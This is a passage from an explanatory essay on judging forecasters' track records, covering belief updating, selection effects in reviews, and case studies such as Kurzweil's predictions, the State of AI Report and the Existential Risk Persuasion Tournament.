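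Conditions are the easiest case, because people can write them down in advance. Christiano posted his terms for the Olympiad before the 2025 contest began, so citing them afterwards would not have been an excuse. A forecaster who thinks of a condition only after a miss can still test it by asking whether they would have discounted a success for the same reason. If an unusually easy exam excuses a forecast that was too low, it must also reduce the credit for a forecast that was high.

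### Do people move too far or too little?

Hindsight bias and these defences both make people learn too little from their misses, but other research shows that people can also read far too much into small amounts of evidence. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked research psychologists to consider an experiment on 20 people whose result was just strong enough to be statistically significant, and to estimate the chance that a repeat with 10 people would also be significant. The typical answer was 85%, but the correct answer is just under 50%. Tversky and Kahneman called this a belief in the law of small numbers, meaning that people expect a small sample to resemble the whole population closely.

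*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) showed that people focus on how extreme a result is and neglect the number of observations. Participants knew that a coin landed on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. After three heads in three spins, the odds that the coin favours heads are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. The probability is the same after ten heads in seventeen spins, because only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters, and it is three in both cases. The median answers were about 85% for the three spins and about 60% for the seventeen. A researcher who is impressed by a forecaster getting three out of three is likely to make the same mistake.

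*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) offers an explanation for both kinds of error. People usually know which way news should move them but have only a rough idea of how far. They therefore treat all news as more or less medium in strength, overreacting to weak news and underreacting to strong news.

In their main experiment, 500 people knew the make-up of two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed them one card from it, and they estimated which deck it was. Changing the decks changed the strength of the evidence. If 60% of one deck is spades and 40% of the other, for example, a spade has a Bayes factor of 1.5. The participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong.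 These strengths are logarithms of the Bayes factor, and the average response fits a simple formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

with strength in natural logarithms. Applying the formula to a person who starts at even odds gives the following figures.

| True Bayes factor | Factor people act on | Correct belief | Typical belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 52% | 54% |
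| 1.8 | 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 6 | 3.9 | 86% | 80% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95% | 88% |

People overreact to evidence that should shift the odds by a factor of less than about 1.8, and underreact to stronger evidence. A factor of 1.8 corresponds to a card that points to the right deck 64% of the time. In a follow-up with another 500 people and unequal starting odds, the switch came at 68%, or a factor of about 2.1.

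The crossing point, where people go from overreacting to evidence to underreacting to it, depends on the task. Augenblick and colleagues also had 500 basketball fans estimate a team's chance of winning after each shot in a series. The fans treated first-quarter shots as about 1.6 times as informative as they were, and last-quarter shots as less than two thirds as informative. The formula fitted to their answers puts the crossing point at a factor of only about 1.24.

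### What this predicts for five resolved forecasts

The five AI tests, three of them passed, favour the fast view of progress over the slow one by a factor of 6. This is well above the crossing point in every experiment, so most researchers would probably move too little. Starting from even odds, they should become 86% confident in the fast view, but the card formula predicts they would reach only 80%. They may move even less, because Augenblick and colleagues, like Griffin and Tversky, found that people react less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength.

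Evidence about forecasters is much weaker. If one person said 70%, another said 60%, and the event happened, the result favors the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.17, and people will probably overreact to it. If four out of five such events happen, the factor is 1.39, which is below the crossing point for cards but above the one for basketball, so it isn't clear which way people will err. They are more likely to overreact if they update after every result. Under the card formula, someone who does this would update as if the factor were 1.66, because the small overreactions to the four hits add up.

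Augenblick and colleagues state that the theory applies only when people pay attention to the evidence and know which way it points. A year in which no AI wins a gold medal is weak evidence for Christiano, so the formula predicts that people will overreact to it. But they are more likely to miss that it is evidence at all, just as the students in 1972 may hardly have noticed what Nixon's visits failed to produce.

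Whether people update too little or too much also depends on the question they ask themselves. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants underreacted to information when they judged which state of the world they were in, but overreacted to the same information when they forecast outcomes. A researcher who sees three passes might therefore be too slow to conclude that AI progress is fast, yet raise next year's forecast too much. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict overreaction when the situation is complex and the evidence is noisy, as in most AI forecasting.

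### Checking a record for overreaction

Nobody knows the correct probability of a war or a breakthrough, but Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test for overreaction from the forecasts alone. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast over time. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero once the question resolves. If someone updates correctly, their total movement equals, on average, their total reduction in uncertainty.

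If a forecast stays at 10% until the question resolves, its uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls from 0.09 to zero. Its movement, the squared change in the forecast, is 0.9² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't. If 10% was right, the average movement is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which equals the reduction in uncertainty. Large movement on one question doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong, because a correct 10% forecast moves nine times as much as the reduction in uncertainty when the event happens.

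Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, moves to 70%, 40%, 80% and 60% as news arrives, and then the event happens. The movement is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.49, almost twice the 0.25 reduction in uncertainty. If most of this person's questions look like this, they are overreacting to news. In the betting market on the Olympiad, the movement across the four prices listed earlier, from May 2025 to the market's resolution, was 0.37 and the reduction in uncertainty was 0.15. The traders may have overreacted, or the news on this question may really have pointed in both directions.

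Forecasts can also move too little. Someone who goes from 50% to 70% in ten steps of 2 points has a movement of 0.004, while the uncertainty falls by 0.04. A forecaster whose revisions usually run in one direction like this violates conservation of expected evidence and should have moved further at the start.

Augenblick and colleagues ran this test on about 260,000 sporting events and some 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. In both, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and the news was weak, and generally too little near the end, when the news was strong. To run the test on their own forecasts, researchers need every revision and its date, and enough questions for surprises to average out.

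Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small Steps to Accuracy*, analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. They found that the most accurate people made frequent, small changes, while less accurate people tended either to repeat their first number or to make rare, large changes. This doesn't show that a researcher would do better by shrinking every update, because the people who made small changes owed their advantage mainly to better initial forecasts, which left them less to correct. Small changes also suit most news about an open question, because most of it is weak evidence. A researcher at 50% who sees a result with a Bayes factor of 6 should still move by 36 points.

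## What happens when only some forecasts are reviewed?

Those calculations assume that the researcher sees all the forecasts, or at least a fair sample. Most reviews cover only some of them, and how much that matters depends on why the rest are missing. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, and is right about the chances. A reviewer who picks twenty at random, or the twenty about politics, should find that about fourteen happened. The same is true of any selection based only on information the forecaster already took into account. But a reviewer who picks twenty because they were in the news for having happened is selecting by outcome, and will find that all twenty did.

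A forecast reaches a review only if someone writes it down, it resolves, the reviewer picks it, and someone thinks the forecaster is worth reviewing. Each of these steps can make forecasts with certain outcomes more likely to be included.

### Which questions people wrote down

Suppose someone holds twenty opinions about the coming year without writing them down, and ten turn out right. If they later mention 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, their friends hear about eight successes and two failures, so a hit rate of 50% looks like 80%.

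Written forecasts avoid this, but the forecaster still chooses the questions. Someone who gets five out of ten hard questions right has a hit rate of 50%. Adding ten near-certainties, such as a world population above 5 billion in ten years (an example from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation), raises the rate to 75%. Easy questions also improve the Brier score. Ten forecasts of 50% score 0.25, and adding ten forecasts of 99% that all come true halves that. Easy questions don't distort a comparison between two people who answer the same set, because both score well on them.

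Some forecasts are too vague to grade. Open Philanthropy quotes one from 1964 that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but the forecast doesn't define "reliable". Whether a reviewer counts it as a hit or leaves it out can therefore depend on their opinion of the forecaster.

A list of questions also leaves out whatever nobody thought to ask about. Someone could have scored perfectly on the AI Digest's eleven questions about 2025 and still have missed the year's most important development, if none of them covered it.

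### Which questions have resolved by now

Suppose that on 1 January a forecaster gives each of ten events a 50% chance of happening by 31 December. If an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each day, the chance that it happens by the end of June is 1 − √0.5, or 29%. On average, 2.9 of the ten should have happened by then. None can have failed yet, because the deadline is six months away.

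| Date | Events expected to have happened | Events that can have failed |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | 1.6 | 0 |
| End of June | 2.9 | 0 |
| End of September | 4.1 | 0 |
| 31 December | 5.0 | 5.0 expected |

A midyear review of the resolved questions will therefore show only hits, however good or bad the forecasts were. If three events have happened, the record looks like three out of three. The correct comparison is with the 2.9 events expected by then, which means the year is going as forecast. If none have happened, the review has no resolved questions to count, even though the chance of that was only 3% and the forecasts were probably too high.

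The mistake also distorts comparisons between forecasters. Suppose a rival gave each of the ten events a 30% chance of happening during the year. Counting only the three that have happened favors the 50% forecaster by (50/30)³, or 4.6 to 1. But the rival's forecasts imply only a 16% chance of each event happening by the end of June, so it was more probable under those forecasts that the other seven wouldn't have happened yet. Counting all ten events reduces the ratio to 1.8 to 1.

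Forecasts that something will not happen by a deadline have the opposite problem. Cotra's forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026 could be proved wrong during the year but could not be proved right until the year ended. In an early review of such forecasts, any that have resolved will be wrong.

The figure of 2.9 depends on the rate being constant. If the events become steadily more likely as the year goes on, as they might when each depends on a better AI model, only about 1.6 should have happened by midyear. Forecasters can avoid having to assume a rate by recording a forecast for the end of June as well as one for December.

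### Which forecasts the reviewer picks

Suppose a critic goes through twenty forecasts of 70% and publishes five that failed. If the forecaster is well calibrated, there is a 76% chance that at least five of the twenty fail, so the critic could usually compile such a list. If the events happen only half the time, the chance is 99%. The list is therefore only 1.3 times as likely if the forecaster is overconfident to this degree. If five forecasts were picked at random and all failed, that result would be 13 times as likely.

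Reviewers can do the same thing unintentionally if they wait for something dramatic to happen before they look at forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how the public attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Suppose two of the last fifty years had a crisis. A forecaster who gave a crisis a 90% chance every year would have a Brier score of 0.01 in the two crisis years, and one who gave it 4% would have a score of 0.92. Over all fifty years, their scores would be 0.78 and 0.04.

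Lerch and colleagues show the same effect with forecasts of a quantity. In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a perfect forecaster knows and a part that nobody can know. A deliberately bad forecaster, the "extremist", adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast. A third forecaster doesn't know the first part and always gives the long-run average.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
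|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's forecasts are closer than the perfect ones on the highest outcomes because those outcomes are high partly by luck. On those outcomes, the perfect forecast is about 1.4 too low on average, and the extremist's is only about 1.1 too high. Even careful researchers make the mistake of reviewing only such cases. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) notes that two recent studies of weather models scored only the forecasts issued when an extreme event occurred, which rewards a model for exaggerating. A researcher who looks back after an AI breakthrough and asks who predicted it is running the same kind of test.

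### Which forecasters people remember

If 100 people each guess five coin flips, about three will get all five right, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. During the 2010 World Cup, an octopus called Paul became famous for picking the right result eight times in a row. *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* points out that the odds against this are 256 to 1, but that thousands of pundits and millions of other people were also predicting matches. If a thousand people guessed at random, about four would get all eight right.

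A perfect record is still evidence of skill. Suppose that five of the 100 people can correctly call 80% of flips and the other 95 are guessing. On average, 1.6 of the skilled people and 3.0 of the guessers will get all five flips right, so someone with a perfect record has a 36% chance of being skilled, up from 5%. A researcher who hears only about the person with the perfect record, and ignores the guessers by starting with a 50% chance that this person is skilled, will end up 91% sure.

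In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang tested whether people who make famous predictions are good forecasters. They used two laboratory experiments and a Wall Street Journal survey of economists' interest rate and inflation forecasts. According to a critical post on Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, the survey data ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and an extreme outcome was one more than 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who had correctly called extreme outcomes more often had larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53.

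Denrell (2013) adds in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the final period by forecasting high inflation when most others did not. He credited a visit to a clothing maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

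The critic on Daily Speculations objected that three years is a short period and that the measure guarantees the result, since people who often forecast far from the average will tend to have large errors. Both points are fair, but the second is close to what Denrell and Fang wanted to show. Someone who makes twenty bold calls with a 10% chance each expects two successes. A better forecaster who makes four bold calls with a 40% chance each expects 1.6. If people remember only the successes, they will prefer the first forecaster. Denrell goes too far when he concludes that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. They can be strong evidence of it if the number of failed bold calls is known, but are weak evidence otherwise.

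### Ray Kurzweil's two grades

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2009. By his own counts, he got 102 of 108 right (94%), or 127 of 147 (86%). For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who studied predictions about AI, split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine of the eighteen people who signed up graded some of the statements, each working in a different random order, according to the companion post. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering site, the corresponding figures were 30% and 57%.

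Part of the gap may come from how each side divided the text into predictions. One commenter imagined four statements, the last three of which depend on the first. If the first is right, the forecaster can claim four hits, and if it is wrong, they can count the whole block as one miss. Someone who does this with ten blocks and gets half of them right has twenty hits and five misses, a hit rate of 80%. Another commenter noticed that the book predicts "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and then adds that local roads will still be mostly conventional. The volunteer graded the first statement false and the second true, although the second hardly needed predicting.

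Vague wording probably accounts for more of the difference. Commenters suggested that Kurzweil called things "common" when they were merely on sale, that he thought new technology was more widespread than it was, and that some volunteers didn't know what was already available. Not all of these explanations count against Kurzweil, so the volunteers' 42% could be too low. But even counting every undecided statement as true gives only 54%, far below either of Kurzweil's figures.

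Armstrong still thought Kurzweil was a decent forecaster, reasoning that he was plainly doing better than chance. When commenters asked what the chance rate was, nobody could say. The grades show at most that Kurzweil judged his own record poorly.

### 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following year's edition. It has graded 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. Unlike most commentators, it publishes every prediction in its original wording, with a verdict and a reason.

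The predictions don't come with probabilities, so nobody can tell from the hit rate whether the authors are well calibrated. If they gave each of the 69 predictions a 50% chance, they should have expected 34.5 hits, which is very close to the 33 they got. If they gave each 80%, they should have expected 55, and they were badly overconfident. Nobody can judge their skill, either, without some idea of how hard the predictions were. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. If a well-informed outsider would have given each event a 20% chance, only about 14 should have happened, and 33 would be remarkable. This is plausible, but no outsider recorded probabilities at the time.

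How the 13 partials are scored matters as much as luck does. Counting them all as misses gives a hit rate of 48%, and counting them all as hits gives 67%. The standard error from having only 69 predictions is about 6 percentage points. One partial concerned a US backlash against data centres. The State of AI Report judged that opposition had become a campaign issue, but the prediction also included an effect on the 2026 election results.

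The authors also draw conclusions from small parts of the record. In July 2026 they named geopolitics and investment as their weakest topics, with one hit, one partial and two misses in each. Someone with their overall hit rate at that time, 53%, would get one hit or none out of four about 28% of the time. Their latest year also looks bad, with two hits out of ten. At a steady hit rate of 53%, a result that bad would occur in only 4% of sets of ten. But the record covers eight years, and the chance that at least one of them looks that bad is roughly one in four.

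### Praise for a scenario

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. In a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. Two events happened earlier than he had predicted. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025. A predicted rise in AI propaganda hadn't appeared. The forecasts for mid-2025 to 2026 couldn't be checked yet.

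The essay does well on the first filter because Kokotajlo published it before ChatGPT existed, so neither he nor his readers can misremember it. It does less well on the others because Alexander didn't count the hits and misses across all the claims, and he disclosed that he was working with Kokotajlo on a sequel, which the first essay's success helped promote. A reader who wants a score would have to list the claims first, then have someone else grade them. Kokotajlo also gave a single story without a probability for each part, so even a full count would have the same problem as the State of AI Report's count.

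The hardest question is how many comparable essays people have forgotten. If fifty people had written scenarios in 2021 and each had a 2% chance of getting this close by luck, there would be a 64% chance of at least one lucky success. If a skilled forecaster had a 20% chance, Kokotajlo's success would be 10 times as likely with skill as with luck, which would raise a 5% belief in his skill to 34%. These numbers are illustrative, but they probably understate the case for Kokotajlo. Few people were publishing detailed year-by-year forecasts of AI in 2021, and a long story can go wrong in many more ways than five coin flips can. Alexander wrote that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time".

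### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of other smart people who had thought about it for a long time. By then Yudkowsky had said that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel's evidence was a list of what he called "cherry-picked examples". In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power building an AI that would suddenly transform the world. Garfinkel also thought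 that Yudkowsky had treated weak arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive, and had never publicly come to terms with this record.

Garfinkel acknowledged that a full review would surely give a better impression. He defended the selection in a footnote, saying that it is normally bad practice but fair when someone is already highly respected and often mentions their own successes. In effect, he was trying to offset one biased sample with another. That can correct the impression of readers who have only heard about the successes, but readers still can't work out the true record, because nobody knows how many forecasts either sample came from.

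Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected strongly to the method. He argued that cherry-picked lists punish people for making big claims early, and that for anyone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought most people without embarrassing forecasts had never said anything bold. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and still take Yudkowsky's general view of AI seriously. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an innovative thinker without having probabilities that other people should adopt. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, added that the probabilities matter for real decisions. He argued that someone 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should value work against other causes of extinction 10,000 times less than they otherwise would, whereas someone below 50% should cut its value by less than half.

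The selected misses can support part of Garfinkel's case. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 99% to each of twenty unrelated predictions, the chance that two or more fail is only 1.7%, so even a critic looking for failures should rarely find two. A short list of misses is therefore good evidence against extreme confidence, but weak evidence against a forecaster who says 70%. However, Yudkowsky seldom gave numbers. He called 2010 "my own guess", which does not suggest 99% confidence. Several of the other examples, including the 2008 debate, concern questions that had not resolved by 2022, as Garfinkel acknowledged.

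The misses are much weaker evidence about how Yudkowsky compares with other people, because Garfinkel didn't search anyone else's writings in the same way. Ngo's main evidence for Yudkowsky was that people worried about AI had moved toward his views over the previous decade, which isn't a resolved forecast. Garfinkel's list was made in 2022, so it couldn't include the Olympiad forecast on which Yudkowsky later gained a factor of 2 over Christiano. In his later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel said he would either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

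### Complete lists, outside graders and doubtful cases

The best protection is a complete list of forecasts, with probabilities and deadlines, that the forecaster fixes before anything resolves. The reviewer then scores every item when its deadline passes. This keeps memory and the reviewer's choices from affecting which forecasts are counted, and it makes the deadline effect easy to correct. A forecaster can still fill the list with easy questions, so someone else should also give probabilities for the same questions at the start. To avoid selecting forecasters who were merely lucky, the researcher has to choose which ones to follow before their results are known, and keep counting those who do badly or stop publishing.

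An outside grader helps when the wording leaves room for judgement, as the gap between Kurzweil's count and Armstrong's shows. But outsiders also disagree. The two groups that graded Kurzweil differed by 12 points, and all the volunteers knew how things had turned out. Open Philanthropy describes a more formal exercise by Albright, in which eight experts independently rated 100 technology forecasts on a five-point scale. Forecasts with an average rating of 2 or better counted as accurate. The top rating was for "a truly remarkable prediction", so the experts had to judge, after learning the outcome, how hard each forecast had been. Hindsight bias does the most harm to that kind of judgement. Graders should decide only whether the event happened, and difficulty should be measured by the probabilities people gave beforehand.

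Reviewers often drop the doubtful cases, which hides how much the result depends on them. Scoring those cases both ways, as correct and as incorrect, and publishing the range is more honest. Kurzweil's score is then between 42% and 54% with Armstrong's first group of volunteers, and between 30% and 43% with the second. If the range is too wide to support a conclusion, the questions were too vague, and better grading won't fix that.

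Reviewing every forecast can take too long, and a researcher may care mostly about the dramatic ones. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores, which emphasize extreme outcomes but still count the forecasts made when nothing extreme happened. A researcher can also safely select by the forecast instead of the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) proposes telling forecasters in advance how the evaluator will choose which forecasts to score, so that they have no reason to exaggerate. The rule has to ignore the outcome, since forecasters who know that reviews happen only after disasters gain by predicting disasters. For example, a researcher could decide in January to review, at the end of the year, every forecast they had put above 80% or below 20%, regardless of the outcomes.

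## Does short-run accuracy show whose long-run forecasts to trust?

Even a complete and fairly graded record contains only forecasts that have resolved. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project had horizons of one to six months, according to Open Philanthropy, and superforecasters earned their title on questions like those. Many of the disagreements researchers care about concern 2050 or 2100.

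The largest attempt to connect short-run accuracy with long-run forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. They answered 172 questions, some about 2024 and others about whether humanity would survive the century. According to the 2023 report *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants first forecast alone, then debated within their own group, and finally debated in mixed groups. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030.

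The experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the long run. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Few people changed their minds during the debates. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, so the Institute could check whether either group's record gave more reason to trust its long-run forecasts.

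### What the first 38 questions showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

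Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that kept moving as before. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because many individual errors cancelled out. The evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule was weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation.

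Most participants greatly underestimated progress in AI and greatly overestimated progress in climate technology, and taking the median can't remove errors that most people share.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

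Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields. This made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology, which is probably one reason the two groups' overall scores were about equal. A researcher who saw only the AI questions would have reached the opposite conclusion about which group forecasts better from one who saw only these two climate questions.

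### How much do the four AI results favour the experts?

The Institute published the probabilities that each group gave to four AI outcomes. Three are scores on the tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (which measures understanding of long texts). The fourth is the gold-medal performance at the 2025 Olympiad.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Factor for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
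| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65 to 1, or 6 bits. But all four could have had the same cause, better language models. If the outcomes always occurred together, they would count as one result, with a typical factor of about 3. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of questions gives 1.6, for a combined factor of about 5.

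The three test scores may also be weaker evidence than they look. A probability as high as 43.5% must cover a range of scores, presumably all those at least as high as the actual one. A researcher who knows the exact score should instead compare how much probability each group put close to it. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of equal width, the three factors would fall to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4, and the product of all four to about 21, even with full independence.

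These are also group figures, which are a poor guide to what any one person believed. Suppose half the experts had given each outcome 40% and the other half 10%. The group's average would be 25% for each outcome, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.39% for the whole set. But individual experts would have given the whole set an average probability of 1.3%, over three times as high. The results would favor the 40% half over the 10% half by a factor of 256, and the 10% half would have done only about as well as the superforecasters, whose average across the four outcomes was 9.7%. The group factors are therefore weak evidence about whether a particular expert deserves more trust than a particular superforecaster.

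The factors also don't carry over directly to the disagreement about extinction. Superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Suppose one of them got that number by combining a 38% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2100 with a 1% chance that such AI would then cause extinction. If the four misses had convinced this person that powerful AI was certain, the estimate would still have risen only to 1%. Test scores provide some evidence about the first probability but very little about the second.

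### Accuracy and long-run risk estimates

The Institute also compared each participant's score on the resolved questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, Epoch AI found that in the survey about AI in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

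Noise could hide a real correlation here. The luck in a score has nothing to do with anyone's views on 2100. It spreads the scores out without making them any more closely related to those views, so the observed correlation shrinks. Statisticians call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability)

Reliability is the same quantity as the shrinkage weight. If the long-run estimates are also noisy, their reliability is another factor under the square root, which makes the observed correlation even smaller.

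*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) has a striking example from forecasting tournaments. Forecasters' accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, but only 0.13 with the accuracy of their single forecasts. One forecast contains so much luck that it hides most of the skill behind it. (The 0.70 is partly a measure of diligence, because the season score also rewarded people for answering more questions.)

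In the earlier shrinkage example, a forecaster's record had a reliability of n / (n + 25) after n independent questions, so 38 independent questions would give 0.6. If luck had a correlation of 0.07 between any two questions, the 38 would count as about 11 independent ones, and the reliability would be 0.3. The table shows the correlation we would expect to observe at each reliability if the true correlation were 0.4. The last column shows which true correlations remain plausible if the observed one is exactly zero, allowing for sampling error with 169 people.

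| Reliability of scores | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.4 | Plausible true correlations if zero is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −0.48 to 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

At a reliability of 0.3, attenuation would cut a correlation of 0.4 to about 0.22 at most. A sample of 169 people is large enough to distinguish 0.22 from zero, so attenuation alone doesn't explain the result unless the scores were extremely noisy.

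The ranges in the last column are too narrow because all the participants faced the same outcomes. If people who worry about AI also expected higher test scores, one strong model would improve all their forecasting scores, and recruiting more people would not remove the effect of that luck. The participants were also a select group, which can weaken a correlation. A correlation of 0.4 in a broad population falls to about 0.21 among people whose skill varies half as much.

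A more basic problem is that the Institute compared people's short-run accuracy with their long-run estimates, since nobody can yet score their accuracy about 2100. Suppose the true risk is 3%, the best short-run forecasters all say between 2% and 4%, and the worst say anything from 0.1% to 30%, with a median of 3%. Short-run accuracy would then predict long-run accuracy well, but it would have almost no correlation with how high people's estimates were.

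Short-run results also can't show which of two people to trust more if both made the same short-run forecasts. The tournament's working paper found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. When two people gave the same probability, the Bayes factor between them is 1 whatever the outcome, even if their forecasts for the end of the century are far apart.

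The near-zero correlation shows that, in this tournament, choosing the most accurate people or giving them extra weight would hardly have changed the group's estimates of risk. The track records therefore don't help a researcher decide between 1% and 6% as the chance of extinction. Forecasters who were more accurate in the short run may still be better at long-run questions.

Other evidence is weak and mixed. One commenter on the announcement noticed that several forecasters with strong records gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged a very small sample and possible confirmation bias. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk, but that skill may reflect either good judgement or just typical opinions.

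### Long-range forecasts that have come due

The direct way to test long-range forecasting is to check old forecasts against what happened. Open Philanthropy tried this for forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Few of the forecasts came with probabilities, and hardly any came with a simple baseline, so nobody could tell how difficult they had been. The incentives to be accurate were usually weak or unclear. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the checkers' two sources had figures for other years, and there was some doubt about what counts as a city.

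The best data come from forecasts that Tetlock collected from specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them after 25 years. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. Over 25 years, about 12% of the possible nuclear changes and 23% of the possible border changes happened. The table gives the average Brier scores.

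| Years ahead | Nuclear: no change | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: specialists | Borders: no change | Borders: generalists | Borders: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. Both groups forecast much better than the no-change rule at 25 years, on nuclear weapons and on borders, so forecasting that far ahead is possible on some questions. Specialists had an advantage over generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

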